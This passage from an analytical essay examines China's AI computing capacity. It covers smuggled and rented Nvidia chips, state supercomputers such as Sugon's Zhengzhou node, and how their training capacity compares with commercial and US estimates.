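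The argument about Chinese hardware has become stronger. More than half of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts are rented abroad or smuggled into China. The American rules of November 2026 target the rented chips. Smuggled chips are harder to keep in service, because Nvidia would not support a large cluster of them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, US officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's report does not name the chips. If the officials are right, one of China's best developers still preferred banned American chips to domestic ones, and would have a serious problem if the supply were cut off.

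But the state sites could not replace the rented and smuggled computing that companies would lose. ChinaTalk estimates that without it, China would still have about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in legally imported and Chinese-made chips. The four state machines would be about 5 percent of that. They could support a few important projects, but not the whole industry. Developers would also have to accept weaker software. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects that they can train on less capable Chinese chips, with drawbacks, when Western ones are hard to get.

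State direction may matter more than the choice of chip. A company must divide its computing between training new models and serving customers. DeepSeek has acknowledged that it lacks the chips to offer V4 Pro to most of its customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A ministry that wanted one model could, in principle, clear other users off the Zhengzhou node for three months to train it. There is no public evidence that any ministry has done so, and Sugon runs the node as a service for many users. A government could also order or pay a large company to train the model, and the company would probably do it better.

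The state could instead let the companies use its machines. Developers do not need to own their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Moonshot or DeepSeek could likewise rent a large part of the Zhengzhou node and bring expertise that the national centers have not publicly demonstrated. This seems more likely to produce a strong language model on a state machine than a project run by a center's own staff.

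Commercial reporting on AI chips does not fully cover China's state supercomputers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies heavily on company disclosures and sales estimates, and its China category does not separate state-owned chips from privately owned ones. ChinaTalk counts Hygon's chips but does not list the processors in LineShine, New Sunway or Tianhe-3. Those three machines have about 21,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 percent of ChinaTalk's national total, so leaving them out hardly affects estimates of China's total capacity.

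The state sites' computing could matter a lot to anyone trying to detect a particular training run. At 15 percent utilization, LineShine could do the arithmetic for a model like Kimi K2 in three weeks, and the full Zhengzhou node could do it in five days. Neither would need to buy new chips, so sales figures would show nothing unusual. Models for weather, materials or military use can be far smaller. The state sites already have enough computing for work of that size, so their share of the national total is a poor measure of what they could produce.

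If Sugon builds its planned second system with another 100,000 similar cards, the two systems would together have about 95,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Epoch AI expects at Horinger by the end of 2026. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion, a single site in the United States, will have 3.7 million by January 2028.
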